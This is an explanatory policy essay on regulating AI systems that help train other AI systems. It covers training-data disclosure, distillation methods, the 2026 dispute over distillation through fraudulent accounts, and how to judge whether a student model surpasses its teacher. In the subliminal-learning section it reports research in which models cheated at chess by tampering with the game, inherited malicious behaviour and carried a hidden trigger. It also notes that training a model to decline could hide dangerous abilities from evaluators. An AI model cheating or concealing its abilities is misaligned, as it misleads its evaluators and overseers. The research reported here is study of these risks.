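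The company adds that reinforcement learning took most of the computation and this round only a small fraction. Those shares don't show how much Kimi K2.5 mattered, because a short round of fine-tuning can determine how a model approaches a problem before reinforcement learning begins.

A regulator who read only the formal documents would not have learned that Kimi K2.5 was one of the data sources. Inkling's model card on Hugging Face, the short description that accompanies the weights, says that some of the training data was "synthetically generated or augmented", and it mentions Kimi K2.5 only as a rival in the score tables. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* has a one-sentence section on synthetic data, which says that the company generates and uses it. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in that documentation and noted that the model card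 was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

Fuller reports can be vague too. SK Telecom says its new synthetic data came from "stronger open-source models" and its own in-house models. This establishes that other models were used, but a regulator would need their names to compare the student with its teachers.

Some model-made text enters the training data without the developer's knowledge. The K2 team describes the code changes in its pull requests, which date from 2020 to 2024, as human-written, but GitHub Copilot became generally available in 2022, so some of that code presumably came from a model. The same is true of web pages written since chatbots became popular. A developer could try to remove such text with a detector, but detectors make errors and are usually trained models themselves, so they would have to go on the list of models that helped. Using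 only text from before 2020 would be more reliable, but the new model would then have no information about recent events.

Even a complete list of a new model's direct contributors leaves out the models that helped make those contributors. GPT-OSS-120B generated a large share of K2-Horizon's synthetic text, and OpenAI has published little about the data behind that model. If a disclosure rule covered indirect contributors, the K2 team would have to report facts that only OpenAI knows, and OpenAI might itself have relied on web text of unknown origin. A workable rule would probably have to cover only the models that a developer used itself and those that the makers of its datasets have named.

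*KORMo* comes close to providing a format for recording which models helped make a new model. For each pretraining dataset, its table lists whether the text is synthetic, which model generated it, what source material that model used and at which stage the developer trained on it. The table has no column for models that filtered the data, so a regulator who wanted to count those models as contributors would have to add one.

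## Distilling a large model into a smaller one

Once a regulator knows which models helped train a student model, it next needs to establish what the student got from them. This is easiest to judge for distillation, which developers mostly use to make a smaller and cheaper version of a model they already have. If a ban on AI improving AI exempts anything, this use of distillation is the obvious candidate.

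### Three ways to imitate a teacher

The oldest form of distillation matches the teacher's probabilities. A language model first computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and then turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together.

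In the crayon problem, for example, the teacher has to predict the arithmetic sign after "60 / 4". If we consider only three tokens, its logits might be 4 for plus, which is correct, 2 for minus and 0 for times.

| Next sign | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Minus | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Times | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Suppose the student starts with equal probabilities for all three signs. Training on the written solution, which contains only the plus sign, pushes the two wrong signs down equally hard. Matching the teacher at temperature 1 pushes the multiplication sign down about 1.5 times as hard as the minus sign, and at temperature 2 nearly three times as hard.

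Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, combined both signals in one loss (the quantity that training reduces). With a weight α between 0 and 1 to set the balance, it can be written as

L = (1 − α) · [−log p(y)] + α · T² · Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The first term is small when the student gives the correct token y a high probability at temperature 1. In the second term, q and p are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. A higher temperature weakens the second term's effect on the weights by a factor of roughly T², so the term is multiplied by T² to compensate.

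When a developer has only the teacher's written answers, the loss is −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt, y is the teacher's answer and p is the student's probability. Sampling several answers to each prompt recovers some of the information in the teacher's probabilities, because some of the answers contain the teacher's second-choice tokens.

Both methods usually train the student on text that it did not write, which leaves it badly prepared for its own mistakes. A student that writes "60 − 4" has to continue from a step its teacher would rarely take. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every position. The student learns to match them, including after a mistake.

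Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, used a loss that mixes the two kinds of text:

L = (1 − λ) · E[D(y, x)] + λ · E[D(ŷ, x)]

Here y is an answer from a fixed dataset, ŷ is one the student has just generated, E is an average over examples, and D is the divergence between teacher and student, averaged over the answer's tokens. They set λ to 0.5, which weights the two kinds of text equally. The divergence can be computed in either direction. The KL divergence above penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, so the student spreads its probability widely. The reverse version penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, so it concentrates on the teacher's top choices. Liu and colleagues used an even blend of the two.

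When λ is 1, the training data contains no text written by the teacher. Measuring the teacher's role by how much text it wrote would therefore give zero, even though the teacher sets the target for every token.

### Evidence that abilities transfer

In an early experiment by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, a large network misclassified 67 of 10,000 handwritten digits. A smaller network misclassified 146 when trained only on the correct answers, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected for its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The large network's probabilities for images of other digits had carried enough information about 3s for the small network to recognise them.

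Sanh and colleagues (2019) applied the method to BERT, a Google model for analysing text. Their student model, DistilBERT, had 40% fewer weights, ran 60% faster, and kept 97% of BERT's average score on a standard set of language tasks.

Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained many pairs of teachers and students to measure how the results depend on size and data. In the formula they fitted, the student's loss on new text is the teacher's loss plus a gap that shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. A stronger teacher helps only up to a point, because a small student eventually can't imitate it and may end up worse. They also found that, with enough text, ordinary training catches up with distillation and then does better.

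Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their post-training study of models that learn to follow instructions. The teacher was a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and the main student was a Llama with 8 billion. Both trained on the same collection of up to 939,000 instructions with answers. With 10,000 examples, distillation raised students' average score by as much as 5 points over plain fine-tuning. With the full collection, the distilled student scored 51.52 and the one given plain fine-tuning scored 51.57, while the teacher scored 66.41.

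The researchers suspected that the student could learn nothing more from the teacher because it had already learned from the same data. They replaced the teacher with a stronger Llama model that had much broader training, and the student's average score rose by about 4 points. The two teachers differed in several ways, so the result can't show which part of the new teacher's training mattered, but it fits the idea that distillation passes on what the teacher has learned that is missing from the student's data.

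The same study tested three narrow tasks with little human data: translation from Assamese, summarising dialogues and school science questions. The smallest student, with 1 billion weights, scored 26.7% on the science test after plain fine-tuning. It scored 70.3% after training on 100,000 questions that the teacher's side had written and answered, and then distillation on the human examples. The teacher scored 91.4%, and students of every size stayed below it on all three tasks.

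DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, produced the best-known students. DeepSeek used it to prepare about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them, with no reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American high schoolers, R1 scored 79.8%. The 32-billion-weight Qwen student scored 72.6%, the 7-billion one 55.5% and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, 28.9%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, scored 9.3% in the same comparison.

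### The case for exempting compression

These results mostly show capability transfer, in which a student gains abilities its teacher already had. Students can surpass their teachers, but that usually takes more than imitation. A compressed copy that is less capable than its teacher therefore gives little support to Miotti's worry about AIs improving each other past any limit.

An exemption would also protect a lot of ordinary work. Toner (2026), who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gave the example of Gemini Flash in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Google distils these models from larger Gemini models to offer customers a faster and cheaper option. Toner added that academics routinely distil commercial models for research. Banning this kind of distillation would leave the large models in use and mainly make AI more expensive to run.

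Tests of the teacher could also help a regulator predict what the student can't do. If evaluators had found that the teacher could not carry out a cyberattack, they would have reason to expect that a student that learned only by imitating it couldn't either. They would still have to test the student, because other training data might have given it abilities the teacher lacked.

### Students far beyond what their owners could build

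A student can be weaker than its teacher and still much stronger than anything its owner could have made alone. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-weight Qwen base model in two ways. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after large-scale reinforcement learning without R1 as a teacher, and 72.6% after distillation from R1. An outcome test would not count this gain of more than 25 points, because R1 scored higher still. The gap reflects one attempt, and more reinforcement learning or a better recipe might have narrowed it.

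The political dispute of 2026 is about this kind of gain. In its February report, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude obtained through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use on their own models, but objected to competitors using its model to acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development.

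Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and described distillation as the core of those companies' AI development. They also alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

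In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, before GPT-5's release that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. In that case, a model's presence on the list is not evidence that it helped produce the original R1.

It is also easy to read too much into the published volumes. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Another estimate puts R1's entire fine-tuning dataset at about 6.4 billion. A third of the extracted tokens would be about 8 to 21 times that amount, though CNAS concludes that it would be orders of magnitude more. DeepSeek's share was also far below a third. If its exchanges were of average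 length, they contained 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than R1's fine-tuning dataset.

CNAS argues more convincingly that skilled companies in a very competitive market would hardly put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them. This makes some benefit likely but doesn't show how large it is. Toner accepted that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but testified that it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. She pointed to Chinese innovation and to other ways American know-how can leak, such as hacking and insiders. She also said that distillation speeds up or replaces some steps of training but can't copy a model wholesale, so the developer still has to run a training process.

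OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* examines whether cybersecurity skill passes from a teacher model to a student. It describes two versions of the same pretrained student. One learned from what users normally see, including the teacher's answers and summaries of its reasoning, and the other learned from the teacher's exact reasoning. The training tasks were programming and defensive security, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training by reinforcement learning, it did better only when both students could use the largest amount of computation tested for their answers, and did worse with less.

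OpenAI concluded that keeping a model's reasoning private may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The evidence is fairly weak, since the advantage of training on the exact reasoning reversed at lower budgets. Both students were distilled, so comparing them shows what the exact reasoning added, not how much either gained from having a teacher.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why a student model may be dangerous even when it is weaker than its teacher. British and American government institutes tested whether it could turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported an average score of 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading US models. Yet Kimi K3 had the best result of any model with downloadable weights, and it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop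 it from helping with attacks. If the agencies are right about its training, a test based on outcomes could classify it as harmless compression. The scores don't show whether the agencies are right, because a company that developed everything itself could trail by the same margin.

An exemption could try to address this by comparing the student model with what its owner would have built alone, but outsiders can't make that comparison. CNAS points out that it requires a baseline model and datasets that outsiders don't have, and training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars at today's scale.

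How much this objection matters depends on the ban's purpose. If the ban is meant to stop AI systems from pushing capabilities past those of any existing model, it can exempt a student like this with little loss. The same exemption would significantly weaken a ban meant to keep dangerous abilities away from more people. A rule about what the finished model can do, such as the cyberattack provisions in the British draft bill, suits that purpose better.

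### Regulating access instead of the technique

Sokhansanj argues that policy should target illegitimate access to models rather than distillation itself. In his view, distilling a model isn't theft, because the distiller gets only the model's answers, not its weights. He also doubts that existing intellectual property law covers distillation. Copyright protects the developer's code, which distillation doesn't copy. Trade secret law protects information that the owner keeps secret, but any customer can get the model's ordinary answers. Using false identities to get around a block, however, may break American computer crime law.

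Sokhansanj also points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's report, although it is among China's strongest developers. Elon Musk acknowledged, while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. Sokhansanj therefore wants a government institute to find out how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities before anyone restricts it further.

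Those who are more alarmed make nearly the same distinction. CNAS defines distillation as adversarial when it uses unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary, and a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates authorised from adversarial distillation. The two sides disagree mainly about urgency. CNAS holds that policymakers cannot wait for complete evidence, while Toner warns that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good by diverting resources from more serious threats.

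The access-based view makes sense for a dispute between companies, but it does little to settle what a ban on AI improving AI should cover. A company has full permission to use its best model to train the next one, and the K2 team needed nobody's consent to download GPT-OSS-120B and train on its output. An access rule would allow both, though the first is close to what supporters of a ban worry about most.

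### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An exemption for compression also assumes that a developer can tell what the student is learning. Cloud and colleagues cast doubt on this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026). They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model named the owl about 12% of the time and the student more than 60%.

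The effect also extended to harmful behavior. Training on insecure code had made one teacher malicious, and a student trained on that teacher's number lists gave malicious answers nearly 10% of the time. Numbers from an ordinary teacher had almost no such effect.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the two models' shared starting point. They proved that if a student begins with the same weights as its teacher did, a small enough step of imitation cannot move it away from the teacher overall, whatever text it imitates. Learning to match the teacher's numbers therefore tends to bring the student closer to the teacher in other respects. In their experiments, the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which had a different starting point.

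In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills could pass from teacher to student in the same way. They trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, had it answer unrelated questions and removed anything about letters or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on the counting test, while its teacher scored 95.2%. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the original study.

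In a harder test, the teacher learned to predict the output of a small, randomly generated neural network. The student explained 38% of the variation in that output, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The student achieved this only when it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities. A student trained only on the teacher's text learned the format of the answers but could not predict them.

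Dubiński and colleagues also passed on a hidden trigger from a teacher model to a student. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and they trained the student only on numbers the teacher produced. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In a chess experiment, the teacher always tried to cheat by tampering with the game. A student trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training.

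The effect is fragile, however. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the wording around each prompt. In one setting, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the test used the same standing instruction as the training, but 12.9% when the test left it out. The untrained model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. The students in *Beyond Owls* were all trained with LoRA, so the stronger results there don't show that the effect occurs without it.

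Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and student need the same starting weights. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), they do, because the student must share the internal structures that turned the teacher's bias into a pattern of numbers. The argument allows for different starting weights if training on similar data produces those same structures. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments that varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture, and concludes that none of them has to match. If that result holds up, it outweighs an argument that transfer between mismatched models is impossible, although models with a common origin may still pass traits on more easily.

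The case for an exemption depends heavily on whether hidden traits pass only between models with the same starting weights. A 70-billion-weight teacher and an 8-billion-weight student cannot have the same starting weights, so if they must match, ordinary compression is fairly safe from hidden traits. The risk would then be greatest when a company fine-tunes a fresh copy of a model on the output of an altered copy, a natural way to build successive versions. If starting weights don't have to match, a small student could inherit a fault from a large teacher even when it scores lower on every test of ability.

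Having people approve the training data would not help much in either case, since a person who read every number list would find nothing wrong. Testing the student for faults already known in its teacher would be more useful, but such tests could easily miss a hidden trigger like the one for women's names unless the evaluators already knew what to look for.

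## Deciding whether a student has surpassed its teacher

An exemption for compressed copies requires someone to check that the student is no more capable than its teacher. A student can be stronger than its teacher in one ability and weaker in another, so the result depends on what "more capable" means and on how the evaluators run the tests.

### Four definitions

Suppose evaluators give both models the same tests, and let sₖ and tₖ be the student's and the teacher's scores on test k. The loosest definition counts the student as better if it wins on any test:

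sₖ > tₖ for at least one k

A second definition compares weighted averages, with weights wₖ that add up to 1:

Σₖ wₖ sₖ > Σₖ wₖ tₖ

The strictest is Pareto dominance, a term from economics. The student must be at least as good on every test and better on one:

sₖ ≥ tₖ for every k, and sₖ > tₖ for at least one k

The fourth considers only a named set D of tests, chosen because the abilities are dangerous or useful in AI research:

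sₖ > tₖ for at least one k in D

Evaluators could instead average over D, but a student better than its teacher at breaking into networks might then pass as harmless because it was worse at manipulating people.

A student that dominates its teacher has the higher weighted average under any positive weights, and a student with the higher average must beat its teacher on at least one test. Neither implication holds in reverse. If a student wins even one test, some choice of weights gives it the higher average, so a weighted average means little unless evaluators fix the weights before seeing the scores.

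### Phi-4 against GPT-4o

Microsoft's phi-4, a 14-billion-weight model from December 2024, is long out of date, but Microsoft published its scores alongside those of its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* claims that phi-4 substantially surpasses its teacher on science and mathematics questions. The report's main table covers 13 tests.

| Test | What it tests | Phi-4 | GPT-4o | Phi-4's lead |
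|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 56.1 | 50.6 | +5.5 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 80.4 | 74.6 | +5.8 |
| ArenaHard | Chat answers, scored by a judge model | 75.4 | 75.6 | −0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 70.4 | 73.0 | −2.6 |
| MMLU | Broad multiple-choice exam | 84.8 | 88.1 | −3.3 |
| HumanEval+ | Python programming, stricter checks | 82.8 | 88.0 | −5.2 |
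| DROP | Reading comprehension | 75.5 | 80.9 | −5.4 |
| HumanEval | Python programming | 82.6 | 90.6 | −8.0 |
| MGSM | School mathematics in many languages | 80.6 | 90.4 | −9.8 |
| LiveBench | Mixed tasks | 47.6 | 57.6 | −10.0 |
| PhiBench | Microsoft's internal test | 56.2 | 72.4 | −16.2 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 63.0 | 84.8 | −21.8 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts | 3.0 | 39.4 | −36.4 |

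Phi-4 has surpassed its teacher under the any-test definition, because it leads on GPQA and MATH. It does not Pareto-dominate its teacher, because it trails on the other 11 tests. Its unweighted average is also lower, at 66.0 to the teacher's 74.3, and SimpleQA accounts for about a third of that gap. Phi-4 would lead on a weighted average only if GPQA and MATH together had roughly two thirds of the weight.

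The fourth definition gives different answers depending on which tests are in the set. Phi-4 passes if the set includes MATH and fails if it contains only the two programming tests, though AI research needs both mathematics and programming. None of the 13 tests measures a dangerous skill, such as carrying out cyberattacks, so the table can't show whether phi-4 surpassed its teacher at one.

Microsoft limited its claim to science and mathematics, but others have repeated it more broadly. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, says phi-4 also surpassed its teacher in code generation. It names GPT-4 as the teacher, but GPT-4 doesn't appear in Microsoft's table. Phi-4 also trails GPT-4o on both programming tests. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) cites phi-4 as showing that students can surpass their teachers, without saying at which tasks.

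The result also depends on when during training someone tests the student. After the first of two rounds of preference training, phi-4 scored 86.1 on DROP, above GPT-4o's 80.9. After the second round it scored 75.5. Microsoft thinks the final score understates how well the model reads.

Microsoft trained Phi-4 to decline questions it couldn't answer, accepting a lower score on SimpleQA because it thought this made the model better to use. The score fell only slightly, since the model would rarely have answered these questions correctly anyway. But training a student to decline requests that call on a dangerous skill could hide an ability it still has.

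### How large a lead has to be

Microsoft used GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA with only 198 questions, and phi-4 might have lost to GPT-4o on a different 198 of the same kind. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives about 3.5 points for each model here. The standard error of the difference is

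√(SE_S² + SE_T²) ≈ 5.0 points

where SE_S and SE_T are the standard errors for student and teacher. Phi-4's lead of 5.5 points is therefore only about 1.1 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 points behind the teacher to 15 points ahead, so the GPQA result alone doesn't establish that phi-4 is better at graduate-level science.

Evaluators can do better by comparing the two models question by question, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. Models tend to find the same questions hard, and a paired comparison removes that shared variation:

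√(SE_S² + SE_T² − 2r · SE_S · SE_T)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. With r = 0.5, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, which is still too large to confirm the lead. Confirming it would require a correlation of nearly 0.7. Calculating the correlation requires both models' results on each question, but the table gives only totals.

Asking each question several times also makes smaller gaps detectable. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that the smallest true gap a paired test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. On the same assumptions, detecting a gap of 5.5 points with one answer per question would take about 1,150 questions.

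The MATH result is much firmer. If Microsoft used the full set of 5,000 questions, the lead of 5.8 points is about seven standard errors, which is far too large to be explained by luck in the choice of questions.

Chance affects the definitions in opposite ways. Suppose student and teacher are equally good at everything, and evaluators run 13 independent tests. The student has about a 28% chance of at least one statistically significant win at the usual two-sided 5% level. Pareto dominance requires the student to match or beat its teacher on all 13 tests. If even the smallest differences count, that would happen only about once in 8,000 tries.

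Evaluators could fix this by ignoring gaps smaller than the sampling error. But short tests have large sampling errors, so a developer could then hide a real lead by choosing them. A definition that allows for sampling error therefore also needs a minimum number of questions.

### Computation, tools and test harnesses

Many models score higher if they can write out more reasoning before answering. On a general capability index run by the research organisation Epoch AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.07 without extended reasoning and 142.50 with a budget of 32,000 tokens. That difference is nearly three times the gap between DeepSeek's R1 (138.04) and the 70-billion-parameter Llama student distilled from it (136.43). Allowing the student more reasoning than the teacher could easily reverse a ranking this close.

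A small student's tokens cost less than its teacher's, so giving both models the same number of tokens doesn't give them equal budgets. With equal money, the student could make many attempts and submit the best. Phi-1.5 beat GPT-3.5 in a similar way, when a second model picked from Phi-1.5's 48 answers. Microsoft compared phi-4 mainly with models that cost about the same or more to run, but put reasoning models in a separate class. It estimated that one of them, QwQ, cost about ten times as much as phi-4 on a mathematics competition.

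A buyer cares about performance at equal cost, but a rule about capability should probably compare each model at its best, since someone who wants to misuse a model can pay for more computation. The amount of computation has no natural limit, so evaluators would have to test several budgets and report the results for each.

The test harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and records its answers, can matter more than the budget. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used features designed by OpenAI.

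In the standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% in that harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness, so fixing the budget would not have removed the difference.

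*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, describes how easily people confused the two results. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations made a large difference for Sol too. Astra still beats Sol easily in the standard harness, by 62.7% to 7.8%, but comparing scores from different harnesses could reverse the order of two closer models.

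According to ARC Prize, the standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A teacher and student from the same company can usually use the same features, but if they come from different companies, the second comparison is partly between the companies' software.

A strict harness can also lower one model's score more than another's. Microsoft measured Meta's Llama 3.3 at 66.3 on MATH, while Meta reported 77. Microsoft suspected that Llama had trouble with the answer format its harness required. GPT-4o scored 74.6, which beats Llama by Microsoft's figure but not by Meta's.

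Tools raise the same problem. In another harness, Astra could run code and wrote maze solvers and small software libraries for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. If the student can run code and the teacher cannot, a higher score doesn't show that training made the student better.

### Leaked questions

A model can also score well because the test questions, or close copies of them, were in its training data. This can make a student appear to surpass its teacher or hide the fact that it has, depending on which model was trained on the questions. Microsoft searched phi-4's training data for passages that overlapped with the tests, but acknowledged in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* that such searches can miss rephrased questions. This is a particular problem with synthetic data, because developers often ask the teacher to rephrase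 existing text.

New questions are a better safeguard against leaks. Microsoft tested phi-4 on the November 2024 AMC contests, which lead to the Mathematical Olympiad in the United States. The company had collected all the training data before the contests and fixed the settings before running the test. Phi-4 outscored much larger models, which makes it unlikely that its MATH result came mainly from leaked questions. Microsoft averaged 100 runs of each contest to reduce the effect of variation in the model's answers, but the scores still depend partly on chance in the choice of questions, because the four contests contain at most 100 different ones.

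Phi-4 did less well on PhiBench, Microsoft's internal test. The developers wrote the questions and made sure they weren't in phi-4's pretraining data. They also used the test to decide how to train the model, which would tend to raise its score, but it still trailed GPT-4o by 16.2 points. The fresh tests therefore support Microsoft's claim about mathematics but not a broader one.

### Imitation that looks like parity

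Human raters can conclude that a student has caught up with its teacher when it has learned little more than the teacher's style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with up to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

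Tests with known answers contradicted the raters. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31, while the 13-billion-weight student scored 20 before this training and 15 afterwards. The raters had apparently responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student did so 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards, and a judge model rated 98% of the trained student's answers as authoritative in tone. Replacing the crowd workers with GPT-4 didn't help much, because its ratings followed the same pattern.

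Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark. A 13-billion-parameter student trained on them scored 27 on that benchmark, closing 7 of the 11 points between the original model and ChatGPT. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that a student weaker than its teacher overall will also be weaker on a specific dangerous skill.

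These results come from small models and small amounts of data by current standards. DeepSeek's distilled students made large gains on competition mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so imitation can transfer more than style. Later studies still find differences between students and teachers that a single score would miss. In *Probing to Refine* (2026), distilled models often solved a problem such as 5 − 2 = 3 but failed its inverse, 3 + 2 = 5, and had more trouble than their teachers with unfamiliar kinds of questions.

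*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares how closely models track what people find difficult. The average correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. For the models distilled from it, the average was 0.53 before distillation and 0.34 after. This suggests that the students were not simply smaller versions of R1. It doesn't show that distillation made them less capable, because a student can solve more problems and still do badly on this measure.

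A student may also answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a reasoning teacher declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended. To test whether a student has caught up, evaluators should therefore include reversed problems, unanswerable questions and material unlike the training data.

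### Several teachers at once

Phi-4 had more than one teacher. For one round of training, Microsoft collected answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and phi-4 itself, and had GPT-4o judge them. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) presents a method that uses a router to guide distillation from several teachers. When a student has several teachers, a rule has to specify which one the student must not surpass.

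Suppose two teachers each excel at a different skill, and the student is nearly as good as the better one at both.

| | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Teacher B | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Student | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Better teacher on each skill | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The student beats neither teacher at that teacher's best skill, but it has the highest average of the three. It surpasses each teacher individually under the any-test and average definitions, but not under Pareto dominance. It doesn't meet any of these definitions if its score on each skill is compared with the better teacher's score on that skill. This second comparison fits the idea of capability growth, in which a student gains abilities that none of its teachers had.

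But comparing the student with the better teacher on each skill can miss the student's ability to combine skills. Suppose a task has two steps, one for each skill, and the scores are independent chances of success. Each teacher alone would complete the task 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5), and the student about 61%. A person who gave each step to the better teacher would succeed 64% of the time, slightly more often than the student.

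If people can divide the work between the two teachers, the student adds little beyond convenience. If they can't, perhaps because the two steps constantly depend on each other, the student can do something that neither teacher could do reliably. Evaluators would need to compare the student with the teachers on whole tasks, with the teachers working both separately and together.

### What a combined index can settle

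A combined index reduces many tests to one number. Epoch AI builds its index from 41 benchmarks and uses models that took several of them to estimate how hard each one is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, describes this as stitching benchmarks together. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

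Epoch AI's index is useful for comparing models that took different tests. A large gap is good evidence of a broad difference in capability, but a small gap is much weaker evidence. The index puts phi-4 at 130.10 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129.08, whereas GPT-4o has the higher average in Microsoft's table. This may be because harder tests count for more in the index. On a difficult mock mathematics competition, phi-4 scored 14% and GPT-4o 6%.

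The formula also assumes that a more capable model will do better on every benchmark. If so, phi-4 should beat GPT-4o on all 13 of Microsoft's tests, but it trails on 11. An index is one version of the weighted-average definition. It can't establish Pareto dominance, because a single number can't show this mix of strengths and weaknesses.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has another way to choose weights. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each ability by how often it appears in the real work of a profession. That suits an employer, but a dangerous ability that is rarely used at work would count for little.

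Epoch AI says that a specialised model may have a low general score even if it is very capable in its field. Its separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity are closer to the named-set definition. Epoch AI also says that developers can train for particular benchmarks, and that new data can change a model's score even if the model's own results stay the same. A student could therefore move above or below its teacher with no further training.

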